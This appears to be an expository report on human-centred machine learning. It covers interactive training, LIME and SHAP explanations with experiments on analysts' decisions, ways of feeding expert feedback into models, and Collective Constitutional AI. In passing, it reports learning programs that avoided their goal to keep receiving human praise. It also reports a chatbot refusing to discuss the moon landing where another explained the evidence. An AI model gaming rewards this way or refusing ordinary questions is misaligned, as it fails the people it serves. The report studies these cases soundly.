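# Human-centred machine learning: involving people in the training and evaluation of algorithms

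## What human-centred machine learning is and where it came from

Human-centred machine learning is the design of learning algorithms around the people who use them or are affected by them, using human judgement in training, evaluation or both. The field draws on machine learning and human–computer interaction, the study of how people work with computers. What people say or do changes the model or determines which of several models is used. This distinguishes the field from post hoc explanation, which explains a trained model's predictions without changing the model.

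### How a model learns, and where people already take part

Machine learning builds programs from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. For example, a bank might screen payments for fraud with a *model*, a mathematical function that takes details of a payment (the amount, the country, the age of the account) and returns a score between 0 and 1. The bank reads this score as the probability of fraud, and an analyst looks at it and approves or declines the payment. The function contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for good values for them.

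For that search the bank needs *training data*, which are past payments labelled fraudulent or legitimate. It also needs a *loss function*, a formula that turns the gap between score and label into a number. One common formula gives a fraudulent payment with score *p* a loss of −log *p*, and a legitimate one a loss of −log(1 − *p*). A fraudulent payment has a loss of about 0.1 if the model scores it at 0.9, and about 2.3 if the model scores it at 0.1. The training algorithm averages the loss over all the payments, adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average, and repeats this many times. If the bank wants the model to reflect its concern for customers stranded at a till with a declined card, it has to build that concern into the labels, the formula or some later step.

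A model can also do well on its training data by memorising it, so developers keep some payments back as a *test set*. Mathewson and Pilarski (2022), in *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning*, advise splitting the data early into three parts: one for training, one for comparing versions, and a test set that isn't used until the versions have stopped improving. If developers use the test set while they are still making choices, the final result will look better than it should.

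Gillies, Fiebrink and colleagues (2016) argued in *Human-Centered Machine Learning* that this impersonal picture hides a good deal of human work, including tuning the algorithms, gathering the data and even deciding what to model. At the bank, somebody chose to predict fraud and decided what counts as fraud, such as whether to include a payment that a swindler talked the customer into making. People also supplied the labels. Some labels come from customers who complained, and others from analysts who declined a payment on suspicion, in which case the bank may never find out whether the suspicion was right. A model trained on such labels learns the analysts' habits as well as the facts.

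People also have to decide how to judge a model's success. If a test set holds 10,000 payments, 50 of them fraudulent, a model that approves every payment is 99.5% accurate but catches no fraud. Model A catches 40 frauds and raises 400 false alarms, which makes it 95.9% accurate. Model B catches 30 frauds and raises 60 false alarms, which makes it 99.2% accurate. If a missed fraud costs the bank £500 and a false alarm £5, and the analyst follows the model every time, A costs £7,000 and B £10,300. If a false alarm instead costs £20, because customers leave when their cards are declined, A costs £13,000 and B £11,200. More payment data can't determine how much weight to give a customer's annoyance. The analyst also won't follow the model every time, so neither total reliably predicts what the bank would lose.

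Mathewson and Pilarski treat all machine learning as interactive, since people always supply the data, the objective or the code. People do always supply these, but a term that covers all machine learning can't distinguish one kind from another. This report uses *human in the loop* more strictly, to mean an arrangement in which a person's responses repeatedly change what an algorithm does next. An analyst who works with a model's output to make decisions is a *user* of the model. If her decisions are logged but never used for training, she is outside the loop.

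### From interactive to human-centred machine learning

Histories usually start with Fails and Olsen (2003), *Interactive Machine Learning*, but the phrase is slightly older. Ware, Frank and colleagues (2000), in *Interactive machine learning*, had people build classifiers (models that sort cases into categories) by hand in a simple two-dimensional visual display, without help from a learning algorithm. Even people with no expertise in the subject often built good classifiers when a few attributes were enough to predict the answer, but standard algorithms had the advantage when many attributes interacted. The journal version, *Interactive machine learning* (2001), added an artificial example in which an expert's background knowledge led to a much more accurate model than automatic methods could find. The case for human input therefore depended from the start on what people knew and on the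 kind of problem.

Fails and Olsen kept the learning algorithm but had a person correct it repeatedly during training. Their program, Crayons, helped people without training in machine learning to build classifiers for camera images. The user brushes over some pixels to mark them as foreground or background. The program immediately trains on those pixels and shows how it would now divide the whole image. The user then brushes again where the division is wrong, for instance along the edges of a hand. In user studies, most participants said they concentrated on the parts the classifier had got wrong. They chose these parts themselves, whereas in *active learning* the algorithm chooses which examples people should label next.

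*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) made such systems a subject of study in their own right. It contrasted them with the ordinary workflow, using a project on protein structures as an example. Machine-learning specialists grouped the proteins and met with biochemists, who objected that two proteins did not belong together or that a group was too small. The specialists then adjusted the settings before the next meeting. Interactive machine learning replaces those long rounds with updates that are "rapid, focused, and incremental". The model changes immediately, in one respect and by a small amount, so that the person can see what each correction did.

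Training a system can also change the person who trains it. Amershi and colleagues describe the Wekinator, a system musicians use to create instruments by pairing gestures with sounds. While training it to recognise her gestures, a professional cellist discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. Gillies and colleagues made this mutual adjustment central when they organised a 2016 workshop at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction, and proposed "human-centered machine learning" as a common name for work across many techniques. They argued that, in practice, people revise their concept of what the model should capture as they select data and see results, whereas theory often assumes that the concept is fixed from the start. Someone building a gesture recogniser, for example, may change her mind about how many gestures it should know.

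Two years later, in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Human-Centered Machine Learning*, Fiebrink and Gillies (2018) presented nine papers on subjects from medical assessment to audio annotation. They concluded that the field was "not a single approach", a fair description that left its boundaries open.

### Two senses of the term

In its narrow sense, human-centred machine learning builds human judgement into the algorithm or the procedure for choosing it. The early interactive systems fit this sense, though their designers used the older name. An MIT thesis, *Interactive and interpretable machine learning models for human machine collaboration*, also fits, since it aimed to build models that present results in ways that suit human decision-making and easily incorporate experts' knowledge. The 2021 review *A Review of Recent Deep Learning Approaches in Human-Centered Machine Learning*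 used a similar criterion to select its literature, including only work with input from real people at some stage of development.

The broad sense also covers fairness, social context and whether machine learning should be used for the problem at all. Its main advocate is Chancellor, who studies the prediction of mental illness from social media. In *Towards Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning* (2022, revised 2023), Chancellor found that existing definitions tied the field to particular values, methods or areas of application, and instead defined it as a set of practices for building, evaluating, deploying and criticising systems with as much attention to human and social concerns as to technical innovation.

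The first of these five practices is to ask whether machine learning is the right approach. A filter that hides disturbing posts from content moderators, for example, does not improve their pay or unsafe working conditions, and sometimes it is better to build nothing. Second, developers should treat a problem statement as somebody's position. Chancellor admits to having sometimes framed mental illness as a yes-or-no state, which makes prediction easier but leaves out relapse and recovery. Third, developers should consider people other than the user. Face recognition at an airport affects the officer and the traveller, but also passers-by in the background and everyone whose photograph was in the training data. Fourth, Chancellor wants computer scientists to accept other disciplines as equal contributors and to reward work with them. Finally, developers should anticipate failures that error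 rates do not reveal, and follow their systems into use to see who bears the consequences. A language system that handles African-American Vernacular English badly has a technical fault, but it also reflects somebody's decision about which dialects mattered.

In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply the broad sense of the term to the systems behind today's chatbots. In a framework that began as coursework in a Stanford class in 2024, they call on developers to consider human concerns at every stage, from sourcing data to deployment, and not only in the late stage when they adjust a model to people's preferences. They include the people who label data, those whose writing ended up in the training data without their knowledge, and those who are affected by a system they never use, such as the patients of a doctor who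 takes notes with one. The paper is a survey with recommendations, best read as a statement of aims, and it does not test whether following all of its advice would produce a better model.

A strong argument for the broad sense is that the narrow sense doesn't rule out projects with no sound basis. A team could collect careful human judgements, train on them well and test the result with users, all for a system that claims to detect criminals from their faces, which is Chancellor's example of an unsound problem statement. The advantage of the narrow sense is that experiments can contradict its claims about algorithms, whereas it is hard to say what result would show that a project had failed to balance innovation with social concern. The rest of this report uses the term in the narrow sense and discusses the broad sense where it bears on whose judgement counts and what a system is for.

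### Three claims that could turn out false

As a research programme, the narrow sense rests on three claims. One is that the goal of a learning system should be a human outcome. For the bank, that means the decisions the analyst makes and what they cost the bank and its customers; accurate scores are only a means to that end. Mathewson and Pilarski ask designers to define both the metric they will optimise and what success would mean for the people involved. The difference can change the algorithm. In the special issue that Fiebrink and Gillies introduced, Kim and Pardo built a tool for people who mark where certain sounds occur in long recordings. They wanted the person to finish sooner, so the tool offered the passages most likely to contain the sound. For a fully automatic annotator, it would have made more sense to ask people about passages the algorithm could not classify clearly. People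 worked about twice as fast with the tool as by hand, but that alone does not show that the more conventional design would have done worse. The claim would be weakened if models chosen for ordinary accuracy repeatedly served people just as well as models chosen for the human outcome, since designers could then ignore the difference.

The programme also holds that designers should measure outcomes with people instead of assuming them. The usual shortcut is a *proxy*, an easily computed quantity that stands in for the human outcome of interest. Most proxies rest on an assumption about how people behave, and Amershi and colleagues collected several such assumptions that failed. Active learning treats the person as an oracle who will answer any number of questions. When people taught a robot that kept asking them questions, they found the questions annoying, and some reported that they had stopped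 thinking about what they were teaching. Other systems learn from rewards that a person gives, and assume that the rewards track progress towards a goal. In experiments, people gave far more praise than criticism, and many of the learning programs then avoided the goal because reaching it ended the exercise and the praise. Amershi and colleagues chose their cases to show why users matter, so the collection does not show how often such assumptions fail. A proxy that kept predicting people's behaviour correctly for new tasks and new groups of users would count against the claim, because measurement would then add work without benefit.

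Lastly, people should help evaluate the finished system. Gillies and colleagues cite research in which people who built gesture controllers judged them partly by which mistakes bothered them most, which a comparison of accuracy figures may miss. Ziems and colleagues describe a chatbot that coaches people to exercise. Trained experts read the transcripts and found its conversational moves consistent with the intended counselling method, or at least neutral, over 93% of the time, but their comments also identified gaps between the chatbot and a skilled human coach. The 93% figure measures how the chatbot talked, not whether anyone exercised more. The case for involving people in evaluation would be weaker if tests without them ranked systems in the same order as tests with them, or if people's judgements were so unreliable that they regularly favoured the worse system.

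Giving people more say in a model does not necessarily improve it. *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) combined experiments on people with computer simulations. The task was to choose which features a program should use to tell whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion. On average, people's interactive changes did not improve the model, and they may have made it worse on new texts. The quick local corrections that made Crayons attractive carry this risk. An analyst who adjusts the bank's model after every fraud it misses may fit it too closely to those cases and make it less accurate on next month's payments.

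## Why explaining a finished model is not enough

Post hoc explanation methods show people why a trained model made a prediction, without changing the model. This may seem safer than letting people correct the model, if their corrections can make it worse. An analyst who can see why a payment scored 0.80, for example, might know whether to trust or ignore the score. Researchers have developed many methods in this hope, but have run far fewer experiments on whether the explanations help.

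### How LIME and SHAP produce an explanation

Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, take one prediction and give each *feature* (each detail the model uses, such as the amount of a payment) a number for its contribution. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It treats the model as a sealed box that accepts inputs and returns scores. For a single payment it works as follows:

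1. LIME makes many altered copies of the payment and switches off a random selection of features in each. In a text it deletes words; in a payment it could replace an unusual value with an ordinary one.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the scores.
3. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original and *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls. Copies close to the original count most.
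4. It fits a simple formula to the scores, a sum with one coefficient for each feature still switched on. It chooses the coefficients that make the weighted squared errors as small as possible, and allows only a few features into the sum.
5. The user sees those few features and their coefficients.

Suppose a large payment from a new account scores 0.80. With the large amount alone, the score would be 0.20; with the new account alone, 0.30; and with neither, 0.10. If all four versions have equal weight, the best-fitting sum gives the amount 0.30 and the new account 0.40. These add up to 0.70 instead of 0.80, because a sum can't capture that the two features together raise the score by more than their separate effects combined. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a strongly curved model may have no faithful explanation of this kind, even close to the case being explained. *Why Should You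 Trust My Explanation?* (2019) pointed out that the random choice of copies adds further uncertainty.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. Here the features are the players, and the payout is the difference between this prediction and the average one. SHAP averages the change each feature causes over every order in which the features could be switched on. If 0.10 is the average score, the large amount adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second, an average of 0.30. The new account adds 0.20 or 0.60, an average of 0.40. Together with the average score of 0.10, the contributions now add up to exactly 0.80.

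Twenty features have over a million combinations, so computing SHAP values requires shortcuts. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes two. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values with a linear fit like LIME's, and Tree SHAP works only for models built from decision trees. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a prediction among the features satisfies a small set of desirable conditions. Their proof covers the arithmetic of the model's score, not whether an analyst who sees the numbers will make better decisions.

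### What an explanation leaves unchanged

A payment that scored 0.80 before the explanation still scores 0.80 afterwards, and the same kind of payment will score 0.80 next month. The explanation changes what the analyst sees, so it can reduce the bank's losses only if the analyst reads it and decides differently.

Human-centred training changes the scores themselves, for instance by retraining the model on analysts' corrections. The bank could also choose between models by how they affect the analysts' work. Analysts could use model A for some payments and model B for others, and the bank would keep the model that led to smaller losses.

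The bank could add explanations to either approach. A good explanation might be all a particular user needs, but that depends on how people behave when they see one.

### Experiments on people's decisions

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the most realistic tests, carried out with the fraud-detection company Feedzai on real payments to an online retailer. The retailer's system automatically approved low-scoring payments and rejected high-scoring ones, and analysts reviewed those in between. In the study, three professional analysts, the only ones available, reviewed 500 past payments in each of seven conditions. They could approve a payment, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

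The researchers measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the payment's value. A wrongly declined payment cost 0.8 times its value: they assumed a one-in-two chance of losing the sale, plus a one-in-ten chance of losing future business worth three times as much. They also added ten minutes to the decision time whenever an analyst passed a payment on. Amarasinghe and colleagues reported these averages:

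| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost (%) | Seconds per payment | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 |
| Data and model score | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9 |
| Data, score and Tree Interpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2 |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2 |

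Tree Interpreter is another method that lists contributions. The last two rows are placebos, one showing features picked at random and the other showing useless ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp. None of the real explanations significantly changed the revenue lost compared with the score alone, and SHAP and Tree Interpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Yet the analysts reported being certain of 33% of their decisions with Tree Interpreter and 36% with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone. LIME also had the highest accuracy and the largest loss of revenue, though those differences may be due to chance.

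The analysts went through the conditions in a fixed order, starting with the data alone, so practice may explain some of the time they saved when they were shown the score. Practice can't explain why they slowed down again when they were given explanations, but unfamiliarity might, since SHAP was the first type of explanation they saw and took the longest. Three analysts are also too few to show how others would respond.

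An earlier experiment at the same retailer was more encouraging. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus and colleagues found that the score made analysts faster but much less accurate, and that explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy. But half of the payments in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the retailer's actual review queue. The analysts also could not pass cases on, and the researchers counted every error equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all three conditions at once, so we cannot tell which change removed the benefit. Their result is the better guide to what would happen in the retailer's actual reviews.

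Explanations can also do harm, as they did in an experiment meant to represent matching scientific papers to reviewers. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the papers and reviewers with material that ordinary people could judge. The 271 online workers read short summaries and chose which of three news articles each summary described. Every article had a similarity score beside it. Most of the questions were hard because the articles covered the same topic and differed only in small details. On these questions, the highest-scoring article was correct only a third of the time, no better than a guess.

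People answered 46.6% of the hard questions correctly when they saw only the scores, but 35.2% when SHAP highlighted the words that had raised or lowered the score. A tool built for the task matched each sentence of the summary with the article sentences closest to it in meaning and highlighted them in the same colour. People who used it answered 58.6% correctly and took about 33 seconds per question instead of 42. Yet most people in every group, including those whom SHAP had misled, said the highlights were helpful.

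An example about a volcanic eruption shows why the two tools differed. The summary mentioned rising river levels, and so did the correct article but none of the others. The task-specific tool highlighted that passage because it matched the summary. SHAP did not visibly highlight it, because SHAP marks what mattered to the similarity score, and the score reflected such details poorly. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the model got wrong, so the experiment probably exaggerates the harm SHAP would do with a more accurate model. On the easy questions, where the score was always right, the groups did not differ significantly.

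Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, examined whether explanations might help most when person and model are about equally good. Many earlier studies had reported gains from explanations, but with models far better than the people using them. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the model 75%, and the model alone 87%. The explanations seemed to help, but only by bringing people closer to the accuracy the model achieved alone. Bansal and colleagues looked instead for *complementarity*, where person and model together do better than either alone.

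They recruited 1,626 people to judge reviews of beer or books, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test, and chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as people. In all three tasks, people who saw the model's answer and its confidence were more accurate than either people or the model alone. For beer reviews, people alone reached 82%, the model 84% and the two together 89%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further, even when an expert had written them. In the beer and law-test tasks, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled. For book reviews, however, explanations helped people when the model was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were easy to see.

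The comparison with confidence scores matters because showing a percentage takes much less computation than producing an explanation. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes further work in which explanations did no better than confidence scores. It also cites a 2024 survey by Rong and colleagues, who found inconsistent effects on trust, understanding and performance, and attributed this mainly to differences in how researchers had measured them. Designers therefore have no good reason to assume that explanations will improve decisions, although the evidence doesn't rule out that they sometimes do.

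### Finding faults in a model

The case for explanations is stronger when the reader is a developer who wants to repair the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether messages from online discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism. It was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME then showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The test messages had the same pattern, so testing on them could not reveal the problem, but anyone who knows the two subjects can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with either.

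Such a cue is a *spurious correlation* because it predicts the label in the available data but has no real connection to it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal these cues to people who don't know what to look for. They planted cues in image data, such as a hospital tag on X-rays or a blurred background, and trained models that demonstrably relied on them. They then asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants knew about the possible cues.

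The median rating for a faulty model was 4 without an explanation. Among people who had not been warned, it was 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation tested, which suggests that they hesitated but did not reject the model. Among those who had been warned, only concept activation lowered the median to 2. This method measures how much a model depends on an idea the user names, such as stripes, so it can confirm a problem only if the user already suspects it. Separate measurements without participants showed that methods that highlight parts of an image sometimes marked a planted cue that the model did not use.

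The study did not test LIME or SHAP, and it used only images. A list containing the word "Posting" may be easier to question than a patch of highlighted pixels, because someone looking at the patch still has to work out what about it mattered. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to compare explanation methods and argued that some may detect unknown cues after all. Explanations are therefore a reasonable tool for developers, who can check a suspicion by removing the cue and retraining. But an explanation that looks sensible is weak evidence that a model is sound.

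### Why explanations depend on what people know

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) offer a theory that explains much of this pattern. They separate three things a person might want to know: the true answer, the model's answer, and whether the model is wrong. LIME and SHAP compute their explanations from the model alone. These explanations can help someone predict the model's answer, but once the person has seen that answer, they don't help the person judge whether it is true unless the person knows something about the task.

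Chen and colleagues give the example of an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. An explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that the model links this string of symbols with the category "sports", but can't judge whether the link makes sense, so its best policy is to accept every answer. A human reader can object that a highlighted word is irrelevant, or that it should count in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues call these intuitions about *relevance* and *mechanism*, and conclude that without them explanations can't produce complementarity in tasks where people don't already know the answer.

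The proof assumes that the model's answer already makes the best use of everything in the model. In practice, an explanation might show that a yes-or-no answer was a close call, which would be useful even to the alien. But a confidence score shows that more directly, so this exception adds little to the case for explanations.

In an accompanying experiment, 242 people were shown a simulated model's prediction and explanation, and guessed from a person's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. People agreed with the model 71% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the two features, and 54% when the names were visible. Among participants who believed that education matters more than age, agreement with identical predictions was 91% when the explanation pointed to education and 84% when it pointed to age. The explanation changed their judgement only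 modestly, in an artificial task that tested agreement instead of accuracy. The researchers describe the experiment as support for the theory, not a direct test of the theorems.

Under this theory, debugging is a favourable case for explanations because the developer usually knows the right answer and can compare it with the model's reasons. But the theory does not imply that knowledge is enough, and Feedzai's analysts gained nothing measurable from explanations despite knowing a great deal about fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model relied on the same signals as the analysts, so the explanations mostly pointed to things the analysts would have checked anyway.

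If explanations need human intuition, one remedy is to build some of that intuition into them. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried this with film reviews that a model had classified as positive or negative. They asked people which words in ten reviews were relevant to the judgement, then trained a small second model to predict the relevance of other words. The system greyed out the words in LIME's explanations that people would probably consider irrelevant.

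In the first experiment, with 118 participants, each person's own choices shaped the explanations. People found the system more useful but the task more demanding. Their accuracy did not change significantly, and neither did their *over-reliance*, the share of wrong predictions they accepted. In the second, with 161 participants, the combined choices of earlier participants shaped the explanations. On randomly chosen reviews, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8% and over-reliance fell from 44.4% to 31.5%. On the fixed set of reviews from the first experiment, there was again no significant gain.

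The improvement on random reviews is large, and the mechanism is plausible. When the model was wrong, the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. But half of the predictions were wrong by design, which made scepticism about the model unusually useful. The comparison group also saw ordinary LIME explanations, so the experiment shows that selective explanations can work better than unselective ones, but not that they work better than a prediction with a confidence score and no explanation.

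### Cases on the border

Selective explanations are hard to classify because their design is human-centred, but the film-review model they explain is already finished. People's judgements train the second model and alter what later users see, but do not change the classifier's predictions. If the same judgements went back into the classifier, so that it stopped using the irrelevant words, this would be human-centred training. Ribeiro and colleagues did something close to that when they had non-experts read LIME's explanations and remove misleading words from a text classifier, which improved it considerably.

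A model built to be simple from the start may still be hard for people to use well. If the bank replaced its model with five rules that fit on a card, the analyst would need no post hoc explanation, since the rules are the model, and the aim of making it readable would have shaped its training. But the designer may only have assumed that five rules are easy to follow. Ribeiro and colleagues note that even a simple weighted sum becomes unreadable with hundreds of features, and Chen and colleagues point out that being able to follow a model is different from knowing when it is wrong. The number of rules is a proxy for what the analyst can do with them. The choice between five rules and fifty becomes fully human-centred when it is based on how well analysts perform with each, rather than on the designer's guess.

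The highlighter that helped people match summaries to articles also leaves the scoring model unchanged. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) nevertheless call such tools human-centred machine learning, meaning any method that gives people useful information about their particular task. The highlighter could also fit the narrower sense of the term if its designers treated it as an algorithm in its own right and used people's results to choose between versions. Even then, the similarity scores beside the articles would not improve, and on hard questions they would still be right only a third of the time.

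## Deciding whose judgement is needed and where it enters

To improve a model's scores, and not only the explanations shown with them, developers have to bring human judgement into training or into the choice between models. They can plan this in three steps: name the outcome that matters, list the people who can judge it, then choose what to ask them for and which part of the model their answers should change. Developers who start from existing labels skip the first two steps, so the people who produced those labels end up defining the outcome.

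### Who can judge the outcome

If the bank wants to reduce the total cost of wrong decisions, including the cost to customers, it needs judgements from more than one group. Analysts recognise patterns of fraud. Customers know whether they made a payment and what it cost them when the bank declined it. The bank could also hire *raters*, people who label examples or judge a model's outputs for training or evaluation. They could tell whether a message attached to a payment reads like a scam, but not whether the account holder authorised the payment. Shopkeepers never see the model, but they lose sales when it declines genuine payments.

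Whether a payment was fraudulent is a question of fact, so a bank should ask whoever is most likely to know. Deciding how many honest customers the bank may inconvenience to stop one fraud means weighing people's interests, and a fraud analyst's experience gives her no special authority to do that. The bank has good reason to ask customers about this trade-off, even if they know little about fraud.

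The list of people a system affects has no clear limit, so Ziems and colleagues suggest thinking first about those it is most likely to harm and those with little say in its design. Job titles are only a rough guide to what people can contribute. In *Context and Participation in Machine Learning*, Suresh (2023) instead describes people by what they know and the context that knowledge belongs to. In a case study, Suresh and collaborators worked with activists who monitor gender-related killings to build models that find news reports of these killings. The team took relevant articles from the activists' databases, then collected irrelevant ones that a model could easily mistake for them. The activists also took part in annotating the data and evaluating the models.

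### Where feedback enters the model

Most experts can't change a model themselves, so a developer has to translate what they say. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, organised the possible translations for models that learn from labelled examples. Training such a model means finding the parameters with the smallest total loss:

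*θ̂* = arg min over *θ* in *Θ* of Σ *L*(*x*, *y*; *θ*),

where the sum runs over every payment *x* and label *y* in the dataset, and *Θ* is the set of permitted parameter values. A developer can therefore change the dataset, the loss function *L* or the set of permitted parameters. The feedback itself may concern single observations or the whole domain, which gives six combinations. At the bank they could look like this:

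| | Change to the dataset | Change to the loss function | Change to the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on single payments | An analyst relabels a declined payment after the customer confirms it was genuine | An analyst marks how costly a mistake on each payment would be | An analyst records whether the customer was on the phone while paying, which gives the model a new feature |
| Feedback on fraud in general | An analyst says that several tiny payments within a minute mean a stolen card, and developers label old payments by this rule | Analysts say that an older account should never raise the score, and developers add a penalty for breaking the rule | Analysts see how much weight a simple model gives to foreign payments, and reduce it |

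The algorithm multiplies the loss by the cost mark. If the analyst marks a missed fraud as ten times as costly as usual, a loss of 2.3 becomes 23, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters further to reduce it.

The new feature lets the model distinguish cases that it couldn't distinguish with more labels alone. Suppose two payments have the same amount, country and account age, but a fraudster was coaching one of the customers by phone. The model has to give both payments the same score, however many labels the analysts supply, because it has no information that separates them. Once the analysts add the phone calls to the data, the model can score the payments differently.

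Developers can often put one piece of feedback into the model in several ways. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a public official who wants a project's chance of funding to rise with the population it serves. The bank's rule about older accounts has the same form, and developers could apply it in three ways:

1. They could copy genuine payments, make the accounts older, keep the label "legitimate" and add the copies to the dataset.
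2. They could change the loss from *L* to *L* + *λR*, where *R* is the amount by which the score rises as the account gets older and *λ* sets how much this matters. If the score rises from 0.30 to 0.34 and *λ* is 5, the penalty is 0.2.
3. In a model that is a weighted sum, they could forbid a positive weight on account age.

The copies and the penalty discourage the model from breaking the rule, but a strong enough pattern in the data can outweigh them. The ban holds regardless of the data, so if fraudsters start buying old accounts, a model with the ban will never learn this. A ban therefore suits rules that the analysts would keep even if the data contradicted them, and most of their rules of thumb are probably not like that.

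The taxonomy lists options from a survey of existing methods, and doesn't show which works best. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues found many techniques for changing datasets and adding constraints, but few that had been used with feedback from non-technical experts. Such experts may not be able to state a constraint precisely. In one of the paper's scenarios, a lawyer reviewing a model that predicts reoffending has only "a general sense of what the model should not do". The developer could show the lawyer pairs of people, ask whether the model should treat the two people in each pair alike, and learn a constraint from the answers. If the model is simple and the lawyer has little time, the lawyer could edit the model directly.

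### What to ask people for

The form of the request affects how much people can tell the developer and how they are likely to go wrong. The main forms compare roughly as follows:

| Form | Cost | Information gained | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: "this payment is fraud" | Moderate for each case, high in total | One answer about one case | A guess recorded as a fact |
| Comparison: "this alert is more useful than that one" | Two or more cases to read for each answer | Which is better, but not whether either is good enough | A choice made for an irrelevant reason |
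| Correction: "the score should be lower" | Low, if it is part of normal work | Where the model is wrong | Too much attention to recent or obvious mistakes |
| Demonstration: an analyst investigates a case from start to finish | High | The order of steps and what the analyst checks | Habits copied along with skill |
| Written rule: "tiny payments in quick succession mean a stolen card" | Often a long discussion | An answer for many cases at once | Vague wording and forgotten exceptions |
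| Observed behaviour: a log of approvals and refusals | Very low | Many real decisions | A decision made in a hurry mistaken for a preference |

The Feedzai analysts took about 79 seconds to judge a payment from the data alone, so 1,000 labels at that speed would take 22 hours. A rule agreed in a one-hour meeting might label 2,000 old payments immediately. But labels and rules differ most in how their errors spread. If the rule is wrong about a tenth of those payments, the dataset gains 200 false labels, all for the same kind of payment, and a model can learn that error as if it were a pattern. Analysts' separate mistakes are more likely to vary and partly cancel out, unless the analysts share a habit. Disagreement between analysts is also useful information, which is lost when a single rule supplies the labels.

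A developer also has to decide how freely people may answer. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues distinguish open-ended requests from forced choices. An analyst who can say anything may raise a problem the developer hadn't thought of, but "I don't trust this model" doesn't imply any particular change. A forced choice between two alerts gives an answer that is easy to use, but the analyst can't say that both are useless.

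*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings with written criteria. About 1,000 people ranked four chatbot answers to each contested question, then rated criteria for a good answer and could add their own. The researchers later scored new answers by these criteria and asked 982 people to rank those answers. Within a pair, individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores agreed with the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of pairs. Lists of up to four criteria did about as well as the full lists, which averaged 15.

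The criteria therefore capture only part of what influences an individual's choice, though no single score could match people who disagree with each other. They also record reasons, which a ranking leaves out. Some criteria contradicted themselves or each other, as written rules often do. One participant wanted the chatbot to "be neutral and take a position on one side". On a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion ruled out religious commentary and another asked for Islamic context.

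### Public input into a model's rules

A chatbot that answers contested questions affects a very large number of people, and no profession is expert in the right answers. Some developers have therefore asked members of the public to help write the model's rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) tried this with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They used Constitutional AI, a training method that rewards a model's outputs for fitting a written list of principles, called a constitution.

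In 2023 the researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, though they excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable statements, leaving 275. Software sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. If 95% of an 800-person group and 40% of a 200-person group agreed with a statement, it would have 84% support overall but score only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

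About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The public version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did equally well in mathematics and language. It explained the evidence when asked whether the moon landing was faked, whereas Anthropic's version refused to answer. Raters found the two about equally helpful but considered the public version slightly less harmless. The gap was 22 Elo points, which means raters would prefer Anthropic's version in about 53% of comparisons. The researchers did not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution, so the bias result is better evidence that the model changed than that it did what the public wanted.

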